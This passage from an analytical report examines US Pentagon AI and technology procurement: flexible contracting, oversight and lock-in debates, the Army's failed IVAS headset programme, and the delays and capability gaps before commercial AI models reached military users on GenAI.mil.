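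Bowne's explanation, "optimal buyer theory", borrows from social exchange theory, which holds that each side keeps up a business relationship only while it seems worthwhile compared with the alternatives. An AI company has plenty of civilian alternatives, so it will favour a customer that negotiates terms, decides quickly and lets the product change as the work goes on. This flexibility also suits machine learning, because developers improve a system by repeatedly training it and trying it on real data. A contract that fixes every requirement at the start hinders that process. Bowne therefore recommended more use of other transaction agreements, wider legal authority for them, and better training for the officials who write them.

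Later events mostly fit the theory. In 2025, four leading AI companies signed flexible agreements for initial sums that alone could hardly have attracted them. They may have hoped for larger production contracts, wanted influence, or thought the work worthwhile.

Bowne's evidence comes from companies that sell to the military. They know what puts them off, but they would naturally prefer a customer who asks for less paperwork, and their satisfaction doesn't prove that soldiers get better software or taxpayers a fair price. If every term is negotiable, a supplier can also negotiate limits on what the military does with its product, and signing quickly may only postpone the argument over them. Anthropic's agreement was flexible and prompt, and the relationship still collapsed within eight months.

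### Objections over cost, testing and accountability

Toh and Ayoub think the Pentagon has given up too many protections for speed. On cost, they first object to the weakening of the Truth in Negotiations Act. Congress has raised the threshold above which companies must certify their costs, from $100,000 to $10 million, and has exempted companies that do not usually do military work. The Act also exempts "commercial" products, which since the 1990s have included military products of a type that civilians use. Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the engine gained commercial status. The Pentagon has applied the same exemption to licences for the Maven Smart System.

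Critics of the act reply that the paperwork of certifying costs keeps new suppliers away, and Bowne's findings partly support them. Toh and Ayoub answer that the law requires only figures a business already keeps, and that suppliers can charge the government for complying. They add that most of the money spent through other transaction agreements has gone to the big traditional contractors rather than the firms the agreements were meant to attract.

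How much the cost objection matters depends on the product. Several companies sell rival chatbots to the public, so an official can compare prices without seeing anyone's accounts. In September 2025 the GSA, which buys for the whole federal government, got xAI's Grok models for $0.42 per agency (GSA, 2025). That price cannot reflect the cost of the service, and xAI may have hoped that agencies would come to depend on it. Overcharging is a more realistic danger with a product like Maven, which needs features for handling classified data that few civilian customers want and has no close equivalent on a public price list.

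Toh and Ayoub note that Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees tests of major weapons and ended its contractor support. The office was overseeing 268 systems at the time. They also describe a naval exercise off California in which one company's drone boats, running Anduril's autonomy software, were so hard to coordinate that the Navy halted work for safety reasons. Anduril later said it had fixed the fault.

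Hegseth's defence is that the Pentagon means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". A cheap prototype that fails early does less harm than a perfect one that arrives after the war, and the boats failed in an exercise, not in battle. But this approach works only if somebody notices the failures, so it is a poor argument for having fewer testers. The cuts may matter less for office chatbots than for weapons, since the office being cut deals with major weapons systems.

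The objection about accountability is harder to answer. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit reviewed suppliers' worksheets explaining how they met the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some suppliers had left out basic details of how their algorithms worked. The reviewers found that the Pentagon lacked the people and tools to check suppliers and depended on them to monitor themselves. Under the 2025 agreements, the Pentagon similarly asks each laboratory to forecast the dangers of its own products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work.

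The companies know their models best, and publishing test results could help an enemy. That justifies some secrecy towards the public, but not towards Congress, whose members can read classified documents. Frank Kendall, who oversaw Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged some use of other transaction agreements, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the agreements risk corruption and contracts too badly written to enforce.

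### Whether several suppliers prevent lock-in

Lock-in happens when a customer has built so much around one supplier's product that leaving would cost more than staying. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic. He argues that the leading model changes every month or so, and any one supplier might fall behind. With several under contract, the Pentagon can switch to the best, and no company can stop its work by withdrawing or refusing terms.

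The move away from Anthropic gives some idea of how hard it is for the department to switch suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael's 10 September estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved, roughly six months after the order to leave. Work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael, who had good reason to present the change as a success, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster. Even on his account, a department with a very strong motive to leave needed more than half a year to finish, so lock-in slowed the move but did not prevent it.

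Officials can replace one company's model with another's on Maven, but they still depend on Palantir because the models run inside its software. That software is now a permanent programme with its own funding, and the Army has combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Some smaller military suppliers, including Shield AI and Saildrone, also rely on Palantir for key parts of their technology. The Pentagon is less dependent on a single supplier in cloud computing, where Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a contract worth up to $9 billion. But all four are also among the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements, so those agreements brought in at most four new suppliers.

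Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) discusses guidance from August 2025 on how the Pentagon should secure the rights it needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives. The flexible agreements make this harder because they give suppliers more freedom to keep those rights. An army with three suppliers can threaten to switch between them in a negotiation, but without the right to modify their products, it can't repair the software itself.

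Using multiple suppliers also creates more work, because officials must secure and test every model and work out which is best for each job. Warren asked the Pentagon how it compares models from different providers. Without such comparisons, staff may choose a model out of habit, and the Pentagon would pay for several models with little benefit.

### Use, quality and classified purchases

A contract is poor evidence of use. Money obligated to OpenAI could pay for a system that thousands of analysts use every day or for an unneeded demonstration. At $0.42 per agency, even heavy use of Grok would barely show in the accounts. Payment records can also omit the model's maker. The military reached Anthropic's models through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, so some of the money for Claude would have appeared under those companies' names, if at all. USAspending.gov leaves out other transaction agreements,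 which helps explain why Harris and Cho found only a small State Department award to Anthropic there.

An outsider also can't judge quality from a list of suppliers. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other software to the models, build agents or use AI inside an inbox. This is one anonymous person's experience, and a CDAO task force was training sailors to build agents that summer, so access may vary between offices. But it shows how the Pentagon can contract with the best laboratories and still lag in adoption.

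Classified purchases are the largest gap in public contract records. Defence agencies with intelligence missions may keep some or all of their AI spending secret, so the NSA could buy or build a frontier model without any public record of it. Contacts between AI labs and intelligence agencies can also begin long before the first public contract. Poulson reported in a newsletter that Anthropic had worked with the CIA and an Australian intelligence agency since at least late 2023, more than 18 months before the Pentagon announced its agreement with the company.

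## Microsoft's headset for the US Army in audits and soldier trials

Contract records seldom show what happened to a product after the Pentagon paid for it, but auditors and testers have published an unusually full account of one purchase, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). IVAS is an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view, and Microsoft developed it for the US Army. The Army received almost 10,000 of the headsets and fielded none. The case is mainly evidence about fielding, because Microsoft had already developed the underlying technology for civilian customers.

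### What the Army wanted from a headset

Defense One's *With IVAS takeover, Anduril looks to build out human-machine ‘ecosystem’* traces the idea for the headset to the Iron Man programme, which US Special Operations Command announced in 2013 to develop a bullet-proof exoskeleton with a built-in display. The exoskeleton proved impractical, but the Army stayed interested in a headset that could do things night-vision goggles could not, such as recognise faces. In 2018 Microsoft won the contract by proposing a military version of its HoloLens 2 headset.

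The soldier would look through a transparent display connected to a small body-worn computer, a radio and three batteries. Thermal and low-light cameras would help the soldier see in the dark. The display would also show a compass, a map and the view from the soldier's rifle sight, sent to the headset over a short-range wireless link. The Army wanted its infantry to train, rehearse and fight with the same equipment, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. DOT&E is the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff Hegseth later halved.

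Some planned uses went well beyond night vision. Army Times (2022) described links to larger command systems that would let senior commanders monitor individual soldiers. Soldiers might also have used the headset to fly very small reconnaissance drones.

### Two agreements that news reports often merge

The Army signed an other transaction agreement with Microsoft for prototypes in November 2018 and later made a ten-year production award. NTSA, a trade association for military training and simulation, dates the award to March 2021 and values it at up to $21.9 billion. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025) and Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* both attach a value of up to $22 billion to the 2018 agreement.

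Before the $22 billion production award, the Army had more than two years of development and testing to go on, but the tests had already found problems. In December 2020 the Pentagon's acquisition chief let the Army buy up to 10,000 headsets, on condition that it fixed the faults and checked the repairs before a larger trial. The production award followed three months later. Roque reported in *Pentagon Inspector General faults US Army IVAS evaluation criteria, service pushes back* that the Army postponed fielding within months because headaches, nausea and other ailments kept soldiers from completing essential combat tasks.

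The $21.9 billion was a contract ceiling that covered every possible sale to other US services and foreign armies. The programme cost about $1.8 billion, or 8% of the ceiling.

### The inspector general's missing number

In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general began examining whether the headset would meet soldiers' needs. The resulting *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) relied heavily on a survey of soldiers after a field test in April 2021. The auditors selected 56 questions on subjects such as communications, mobility and survivability, and counted the positive, neutral and negative answers. The Pentagon blacked out the results in the published version, so outsiders know only that opinions were mixed.

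Programme officials had surveyed soldiers repeatedly but had never decided how satisfied soldiers needed to be before the Army went ahead. The auditors blamed Army policy, which did not require a minimum level of satisfaction. Programme officials had told the auditors that soldiers would not use the headset unless they loved it. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

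The Army called the warning "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army’s futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*. Douglas Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, objected that the auditors had treated a ceiling as a likely cost. He also argued that acceptance was too subjective to be a good measure, since tiredness, bad weather and fondness for familiar equipment all affect it. Soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced their horses.

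Bush was right about the ceiling, as the final cost showed. The point about horses is also reasonable, and fits Horowitz's theory that armed forces struggle with technology that upsets their habits. But the auditors wanted each programme to set its own minimum in advance. Without one, officials could treat almost any survey result as good enough. The auditors had not asked for the same figure across all programmes, or for soldiers' opinions to override everything else.

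Bush agreed to one of the three recommendations, partly agreed to another and rejected the third. The auditors left all three unresolved because the Army refused to set the minimum that Bush would have to verify the headset had met.

### The 2022 trials

By January 2022 DOT&E had concluded that the headset "has not yet demonstrated the capability to serve as a fighting goggle", Stars and Stripes (2022) reported. In March, soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tried a prototype with an improved display. Display quality varied between headsets, and soldiers were no more satisfied with the sensors or with their ability to recognise enemy forces.

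The main trial took place at Fort Bragg in May and June. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and another with its usual equipment. Soldiers also used both sets of equipment on three live-fire ranges, by day and by night. They fired individually from a fixed position, then while moving in pairs and then as a squad.

The Army company did better on its missions with its old equipment than with IVAS. When shooting in pairs on the range, soldiers wearing IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, eyestrain, neck strain or disorientation. They also complained of poor vision in low light and difficulty telling friend from foe.

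This trial is the best evidence of how the headset performed, because it measured what soldiers did and compared IVAS with the equipment it would replace. Bush's argument about subjective opinions does not account for missed targets, though familiarity with the old goggles may have helped the soldiers who wore them. The trial was small, with one company and only one mission using the old equipment. DOT&E's public summary gives no scores and reports worse shooting on only one of the three ranges, a detail that later accounts often leave out.

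Soldiers and their leaders in the trial reported that the headset improved navigation and the coordination of unit movements, according to Stars and Stripes, which relayed a Bloomberg report on DOT&E's unpublished findings. Nickolas Guertin, then head of DOT&E, recommended improvements before wide deployment but did not call for cancellation.

In its next annual report, DOT&E said it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective in operations because the version it tested was not representative of what would go into production. Yet the Army bought 5,000 headsets of that version in 2022.

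### From the factory to storage

Congress became more cautious than the Army. It withheld $350 million of procurement money for 2022 until the main trial ended. It later refused a request for 6,900 more headsets and instead provided $40 million to develop a new version, according to Engadget's *Microsoft wants to hand off much of its Army HoloLens program*.

In 2023 the Army still bought 5,000 version 1.1 headsets, which had a better low-light sensor. By then Microsoft was also working on version 1.2, with a slimmer visor and better-balanced weight. Soldiers who tried it at Fort Drum, New York, that August liked the new shape, and the Army approved further development, according to Nextgov's *Army headset’s latest version clears hurdle, but service wishlist remains long* (2023). Two infantry squads tested version 1.2 again in August 2024. DOT&E observed this and other events but did not count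 them as operational tests, because the programme office had not designed them to reproduce realistic combat conditions.

A fuller assessment of version 1.2 was due in April 2025. In February, Microsoft asked the Army to transfer the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company founded by Palmer Luckey, the main inventor of the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset. The Army approved the transfer on 10 April. It cancelled the assessment that month and, according to DOT&E, stopped testing and production.

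In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) put the cost at an estimated $1.8 billion and found that nearly 10,000 headsets would go into storage. In July, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) confirmed that the Army would field none of the three versions. It cited an Army evaluation in which soldiers found the headsets hard to wear and no better than what they already had.

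The Army argues that version 1.2 solved much of the problem. Its spokesperson, Ellen Lovett, told Task & Purpose that the more than 400 prototypes of that version were reliable enough and worked well enough in low light, but were "unaffordable to produce at scale". Engadget, citing Bloomberg, reported a projected price of $80,000 per headset. At that price, the 121,500 headsets the Army once planned to buy would have cost about $9.7 billion.

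GAO disagrees about the quality of version 1.2, having found that it did not adequately address soldiers' complaints about low light and weight. The early trials at Fort Drum give Lovett's account some support, but the assessment that could have settled the disagreement never took place. The Army also acknowledged that it had bought the first 10,000 headsets before deciding not to field them.

Some soldiers have used IVAS outside tests. Troops told Task & Purpose in August 2025 that they wore the headsets on patrols at the border with Mexico, and Lovett confirmed that version 1.2 prototypes had gone there. But the Army designed the headset for infantry combat, and using a few hundred prototypes on border patrols does not amount to fielding it.

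### Why the programme failed

The Army began large-scale production before it had good evidence that the headset worked in the field. The table lists the Army's buying decisions alongside what it knew at the time.

| Date | Evidence from tests | Army or Pentagon decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Soldier tests have found problems | Pentagon permits the purchase of up to 10,000 headsets |
| March 2021 | No full operational trial yet | Army makes the production award |
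| May to June 2022 | Soldiers do worse with version 1.0 than with old equipment | Army plans to field 5,000 headsets each of versions 1.0 and 1.1 |
| 2023 | No operational test of version 1.1 | Army buys 5,000 headsets of version 1.1 |
| April 2025 | No operational test of version 1.2 | Army cancels the planned assessment and transfers the contract |

The Army could have waited for the 2022 trial before starting production. It would still have lost what it had spent on prototypes, but might have avoided most of the cost of the 10,000 headsets. GAO's figures put software for versions 1.0 and 1.1 at $8.32 million, or 0.64% of the total, so the production effort must have cost roughly $1.3 billion, or $130,000 per headset. The same method gives about $545 million for developing version 1.2. The two estimates add up to roughly the $1.8 billion that GAO reported, so the prototypes built before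 December 2020 may be an additional cost.

The Army promised to put soldiers at the centre of the design, and it collected a lot of feedback from them. Shephard Media's *IVAS programme has made major progress, says US Army Chief of Staff* counted more than 30 test events, over 1,000 soldiers and nearly 100,000 hours of user feedback. In its scorecard, GAO gave the programme full marks for collecting feedback, but in the accompanying assessment it criticised the programme for not acting on enough of it. Soldiers made the same complaints about low light and weight for years. The number of hours therefore shows little about whether engineers fixed what soldiers disliked.

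IVAS was harder to repair because it was not modular. In a modular system, engineers can replace a part, such as a camera, without rebuilding everything around it. Without that design, the Army cannot update the stored headsets or reuse their components when better sensors become available, so GAO calls them obsolete even though they are only a few years old.

IVAS also depended on too many unproven technologies at once. In 2020 GAO counted 15 critical technologies that Microsoft had to develop and combine, initially within 24 months, a schedule GAO considered aggressive. The Pentagon's research and engineering office rated the technology risk high, though an Army engineering command was less concerned. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general, told a House hearing in June 2026 that the Army's fast-moving requirements had led it to adopt "immature technologies", which caused redesigns,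 delays and higher costs.

Each of these problems made the others worse. The immature technology would have mattered less if the Army had bought only a few hundred headsets, and a modular design might have let Microsoft improve the ones it had already delivered.

### How much was the Army's fault, and how much Microsoft's?

Microsoft made a headset that gave most testers physical symptoms. Several rounds of changes failed to fix the low-light sensors, and the uneven displays in March 2022 suggest poor quality control. The company also knew more than the Army about augmented reality and its side effects. The Congressional Research Service notes that some users of commercial headsets have similar symptoms, but an infantry soldier, unlike an office worker, cannot take the headset off when it becomes uncomfortable.

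The Army chose to put so many functions into one device, set the schedule, and decided how many headsets to buy and when. Bush told the auditors that the Army had based the quantity on the funding available when it decided to start production. This explains how it could order thousands of headsets without evidence that soldiers would do better with them.

The audits are likely to make the Army look worse than Microsoft, because inspectors general and the GAO examine how the government manages its programmes. They could review the Army's plans and question its officials, but their reports contain much less about decisions inside Microsoft. A fuller record might increase the company's share of the blame.

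Even so, the Army seems more responsible than Microsoft for the size of the loss. Microsoft was responsible for many of the headset's faults, but it could not make the Army keep buying after a poor trial. Changing the supplier also changed less than it might appear. A person familiar with the negotiations told Defense One that Microsoft's IVAS team would move to Anduril. Microsoft was to remain a preferred cloud computing provider.

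The Army bought from a commercial technology company, using a flexible contract and a fast procurement process, as Bowne and other reformers recommend. This approach helped it get headsets quickly, but nobody had to show that the headsets were better than ordinary goggles before production began. The case is a warning against judging procurement reform only by how soon the first deliveries arrive.

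### Twelve years to a first capability

GAO uses IVAS as an example of a wider problem. It found in 2026 that the Pentagon now expects its major programmes to take over 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. The figure will probably rise, because several delayed programmes do not yet have new delivery dates.

The average covers major defence programmes such as ships, aircraft and missiles, so it is a poor guide to installing a chatbot. IVAS does not belong in it either, because the Army ran the headset programme under a faster process, the "middle tier of acquisition", in which each effort should take no more than five years. Three successive efforts took seven years and produced nothing the Army would field. Eighteen of the 40 programmes that entered this process between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies.

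GAO has studied leading companies since 2022 and contrasts them with the Pentagon. These companies review the business case for a product at least every six months and drop features that are not ready. They commit the largest sums only after validating a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers would find useful. They then improve it in later versions. The Pentagon typically sets cost, schedule and performance at the start. Its officials also have a reason to commit money quickly, because another programme may get whatever they leave unspent.

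To illustrate the difference, GAO imagines a company that spends $10 billion over ten years on a "Smartphone of the Future" without testing it on users. By the time the phone is ready, competitors have released five generations of better phones. The Army's approach was somewhat better, because it released several versions of IVAS, as commercial companies do, and tested them with many soldiers. But it lacked those companies' discipline of stopping when customers dislike a product.

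GAO's comparison is useful but favours companies, because GAO studied leading firms rather than a random sample that would include many failures. An army also has less freedom to issue an imperfect first version than a phone maker selling to enthusiasts, since imperfect goggles may get someone killed. Companies can judge demand from sales, but an army usually has to rely on trials and surveys, which makes it more important to decide beforehand what result would justify production.

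### The successor, and what the headset shows about AI

The Army has replaced IVAS with a programme called Soldier Borne Mission Command. Army Times reported that in September 2025 Anduril announced a $159 million award for initial prototypes and advertised its design as drawing on 260,000 hours of soldier input from IVAS. A second company, Rivet, is developing rugged smart glasses. Its chief executive, Dave Marra, said in an interview for *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) that Rivet has delivered its first 70 prototypes.

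The Army appears to have learned some lessons from IVAS. It plans a modular design, has two companies competing, and is lending version 1.2 headsets to brigades so that soldiers' reactions can influence the first phase. Anduril has built hundreds of first-phase systems, and the 75th Ranger Regiment has tested some of them. The company plans to supply hundreds of upgraded prototypes for tests starting in early 2027 and expects that the Army may choose between competitors in 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2*. It is not yet clear whether the Army will act on bad results.

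IVAS is weak evidence about how well armed forces adopt AI. Its software accounted for only about 6% of the cost of the efforts GAO assessed, and most of the faults soldiers reported came from the screen, the sensors or the headset's weight. The first agreement predates ChatGPT by four years, and the headset was not built around a frontier model. Microsoft began adding Anduril's Lattice software, which uses machine learning to identify and track objects, only in September 2024. A ministry that failed to field IVAS could still give its office staff a chatbot quickly, although security approval also causes delays.

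The Space Force's new control system for GPS satellites is a closer comparison for AI than the headset, because it was mostly software. The Space Force cancelled it in April 2026 after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. GAO picked both programmes as examples of waste, so they can't show how often military technology projects fail. But the satellite system does show that the headset could have failed even without its hardware problems.

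IVAS is better evidence about the gap between buying a product and fielding it. The Army had thousands of advanced headsets in 2024, so a count of deliveries could have wrongly suggested that it was ahead of other armies. The GenAI.mil user count could mislead in the same way. A trial like the one at Fort Bragg, in which the same unit does the same job with and without the new tool, would be much more informative.

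The successor will depend more directly on frontier AI. Anduril plans to use Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude to turn a soldier's spoken orders into commands for machines, according to a May 2026 РБК-Україна article based on MIT Technology Review's reporting, *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude* ("The US Army is testing combat AR glasses that support Gemini and Claude"). By then the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic's products removed from its own systems, so Claude may not be in the final version. Marra similarly wants soldiers to give orders to an AI agent that would direct robots and drones.

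Better AI will not remove the physical problems and could make some of them worse. The models have to run on the soldier's own equipment because there is no 5G network at the front. That takes powerful processors and large batteries, and American soldiers already carry more than 45 kilograms. Anduril has moved the battery of its self-funded EagleEye headset into the chest armour to take weight off the head. Former soldiers and analysts at RAND also worry that soldiers will lose concentration if they have to follow radio messages, graphics and their surroundings at once. Mass production is unlikely before 2028, ten years after the Army signed its first agreement with Microsoft.

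## The delay between public release and military use

A chatbot can reach military staff much sooner than a headset, because a company has already built it and most staff already have computers. The military still has to approve it, arrange secure hosting and agree terms. Comparing the date a company released a model with the date military staff could first use it gives the most direct public evidence of who gets access first. Pentagon staff waited nearly four years for ChatGPT, but some national security agencies have had models that companies never released to the public.

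### When each model arrived

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Gemini for Government. Google Cloud (2025) announced that the product would serve three million staff at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026.

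| Model or product | Public release | Military agreement | First military availability | Network | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, isolated Microsoft version | 2023 | Not public | 2024 | Isolated service for US intelligence agencies | Roughly a year |
| Claude, version not named | March 2024, if it was Claude 3 Opus | Not public | June 2024 | Classified | About three months, if so |
| Claude Gov | None | Not public | By June 2025 | Classified | None |
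| Gemini for Government, version not named | Unclear | July 2025 | 9 December 2025 | Impact Level 5 | Five months from agreement |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | As above | April 2026 | Impact Level 5 | Eight weeks from public release |
| ChatGPT Mil, version not named | Late 2022 for the first ChatGPT | June 2025, with the GenAI.mil plan announced on 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Impact Level 5 | 203 days from announcement |
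| Grok for Government, version not named | 2023 for the first Grok | July 2025, with a GenAI.mil agreement that December | 31 August 2026 | Impact Level 5 | About eight months from the December agreement |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model in the table with a known version and known dates for both public release and military use. The Pentagon's announcement of ChatGPT Mil describes file uploads, projects and custom chatbots but doesn't name the model. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists "auto, fast and expert" reasoning modes for the new Grok but doesn't give a version either. Without a version, an outsider can tell when the product arrived but not how old its technology was.

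The June 2024 date for Claude rests on Anthropic's own account, given in 2026 during its dispute with the Pentagon. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a set of test results for AI models, dates Claude 3 Opus to March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to June, so the model could have been new or up to three months old, or older if Anthropic installed an earlier one. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called Anthropic the first "frontier AI company" on the government's classified networks. That claim could still be true if Microsoft was there first, since Microsoft is not mainly a model maker. Microsoft launched its isolated GPT-4 in 2024, according to *Anthropic releases custom AI chatbot for classified spy work*.

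Claude Gov is the clearest case of the government having AI models that the public did not. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025) reported that agencies were already using the models in classified settings when Anthropic announced them. Anthropic had adapted them to refuse less often when handling classified material and to work better in languages that matter to intelligence agencies. There is no public sign that they were more capable than ordinary Claude in other ways, so the government's lead was in access to a specialised product.

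Classified users had a frontier company's model about 18 months before GenAI.mil offered one to ordinary staff, although the sensitivity of their work alone would suggest the opposite order. The likely reason is that a small installation can serve a few analysts but not three million people. The same thing may have happened in 2026, when Maven switched from Claude to other models, apparently including ChatGPT and Grok, some months before those two reached the department's ordinary staff.

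The Pentagon also trailed the rest of the US government. Federal agencies had been using ChatGPT since at least January 2025, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026), 19 months before it reached GenAI.mil.

### What fills the gap

Most of the known delay comes from building a secure place for the model to run. A former defence official called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Pentagon has to find the computing power, keep track of users and what each is allowed to see, gather the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

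A company's existing cloud can shorten the work. Google sells the government its ordinary commercial cloud and uses software to keep government data separate. That cloud already had Impact Level 5 approval when GenAI.mil opened. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said this approach gets new software approved faster than competitors' physically separate data centres do. She has a commercial interest in the claim, but the dates are consistent with it. Google took five months to get from its 2025 agreement to GenAI.mil, while OpenAI, which had to engineer ChatGPT Mil separately from its commercial service, took 14.

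In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained that secret work runs on isolated, "air-gapped" clouds that only the government can use. A company cannot update a model there by changing it on its own servers. The engineers who install and repair the model also need security clearances, which can take months to obtain, so a laboratory with few cleared staff will be slow however good its model is.

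Disagreements over terms of use can also delay military adoption. When GenAI.mil opened, its menu suggested that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok were coming soon. Claude never arrived because of a dispute over permitted uses. Such disputes can last longer than any security test, and hiring more testers doesn't shorten them.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's 203 days each of these things took. Work on the military version began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI manager expected it to launch in early July, but it launched about eight weeks later than that. Grok was also late. Pentagon leaders had promised it for "early 2026", according to a news item on the website of JTNC, a military networking centre.

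### The thirty-day target

The Pentagon's 30-day target for installing new models comes from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In it, Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and made the target a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model in the table to come out after the order. Dahut said in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that GenAI.mil got it "only eight weeks" after commercial customers, which is nearly twice the 30-day target. But military users had already had a preview version for several weeks. The strategy does not define "deployed", and if the preview counts, the Pentagon may have come close to the target or even met it.

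It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon met its target with ChatGPT, because the target is counted from a model's public release and the 203 days from an announcement. OpenAI could have installed a model in August that was less than a month old, in which case the Pentagon would have met its target for that model even though staff had waited almost seven months for ChatGPT.

The target makes more sense for updates than for first installations. Once the Defense Information Systems Agency has built an environment and the NSA has attacked it, adding a newer model from the same company presumably takes less work. Eight weeks is therefore a better guess than 203 days for the next version of ChatGPT, though the eight-week figure comes from a single update by the company with the easiest route.

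Hegseth also targeted the causes of delay, listing security authorisations, testing and contracting among the "blockers" to eliminate. He set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. This could shorten the wait, but the NSA uses part of that time to check whether a model can leak three million people's documents. Faster approval is good evidence of better access only if the checks are as thorough as before.

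The CDAO must send the deputy secretary monthly figures on how quickly the strategy's main projects, including GenAI.mil, deploy new tools. Those figures would settle most of the uncertainty in the table if the Pentagon published them with version numbers.

### What 203 days was worth in capability

A delay leaves military users further behind when models improve quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

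The 203 days from 9 February to 31 August are about 6.7 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is 1.85 doublings, which multiplies the length of task a model can manage by about 3.6 (2^1.85). So if the best model in February could manage a ten-hour task half the time, the best public model at the end of August could manage a task of about 36 hours with the same success rate.

The gap between soldiers and civilians would be 3.6 times only if OpenAI chose the best available version in February and never changed it. That is the most doubtful assumption. Newer OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, had reached a government cloud by June, and OpenAI had good reason to use a recent model in a product for three million users. A model that was the best available two months before launch would have left a gap of about 1.5 times.

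The result also depends on the doubling time and on which delay one uses.

| Delay | Doubling time | Doublings | Gap in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 days | 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
| 203 days | 89 days (METR, January 2026, for models since 2024) | 2.3 | 4.9 times |
| 203 days | 4.8 months (*WeirdML Time Horizons*) | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| Eight weeks, as for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
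| 30 days, the strategy's target | 3.6 months | 0.3 | 1.2 times |

METR's (2026) January rate was faster partly because it revised its scores for older models downwards and for recent ones upwards. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the time-horizon method to a different set of tasks. METR's trend holds up fairly well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The calculation here needs only the doubling time.

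*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models in 2026 were well past the 30-minute mark, so the 3.6-fold gap in task length probably reflects a real difference in ability, but it does not mean 3.6 times as much useful work.

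METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and results that are harder to score. Much of the work staff do on GenAI.mil is drafting and summarising, and a model from February may do that nearly as well as one from August.

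Finally, the calculation covers only one product. Staff who were waiting for ChatGPT could use Gemini 3.1 Pro from April, so the department's overall loss was smaller. Some civilians also lacked the newest model, because employers have their own security reviews and contracts. A bank that took three months to approve a chatbot, for example, would also have gone without the latest model during that time.

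### How many people use GenAI.mil

Access matters only if people use it. Officials have published several large totals for GenAI.mil, but their descriptions of what they counted differ.

| Date in 2026 | Number | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date |
| Late April | More than 1.3 million | "Regularly using" the portal |
| 1 May | More than 1.3 million | Had used it since launch |
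| 12 June | 1.5 million | Using AI "every day" |
| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | "Users" |
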